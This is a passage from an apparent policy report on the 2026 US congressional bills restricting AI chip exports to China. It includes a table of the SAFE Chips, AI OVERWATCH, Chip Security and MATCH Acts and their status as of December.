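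Huang's resignation in November gave the bills new momentum. He left after reports of a relationship with a businesswoman whom American authorities suspected of spying for China, an allegation Beijing denied. House Speaker Mike Johnson then described "a developing consensus" for limiting chip exports.

Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). His approval was the last congressional leaders needed to add three bills to the defence package (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). The table shows where the main proposals stood on 4 December.

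| Bill | Main effect | Status |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE Chips Act | Refuse H200-class licences for at least 30 months | No recorded action since referral |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Ban Blackwell-class chips for 18 months; 30-day review of other licences; limits on remote access | Cleared for the defence bill |
| Chip Security Act | Location tracking or inventory checks for exported chips | Cleared for the defence bill |
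| MATCH Act | Limit sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment | Cleared for the defence bill |

Congress had not yet passed the package. Even if it does, the H200 will remain available to China case by case.

Legislators made little use of Beijing's refusal. Moolenaar did not mention it in his December letter, although the Financial Times had already reported the plan for limited access. Roll Call's account of the January committee debate does not mention the customs order, nor does Banks's July announcement. The order was awkward for both sides because it made a ban look less urgent and the promised benefits of selling look doubtful.

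The US Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), as introduced in April, came closest to addressing the issue. It would have required the Commerce Department to determine whether China would "cease or reduce" its efforts to make its own chips if it could buy American ones. Sacks's strategy depended on China doing so, but Beijing's conduct since January suggests that it would not.
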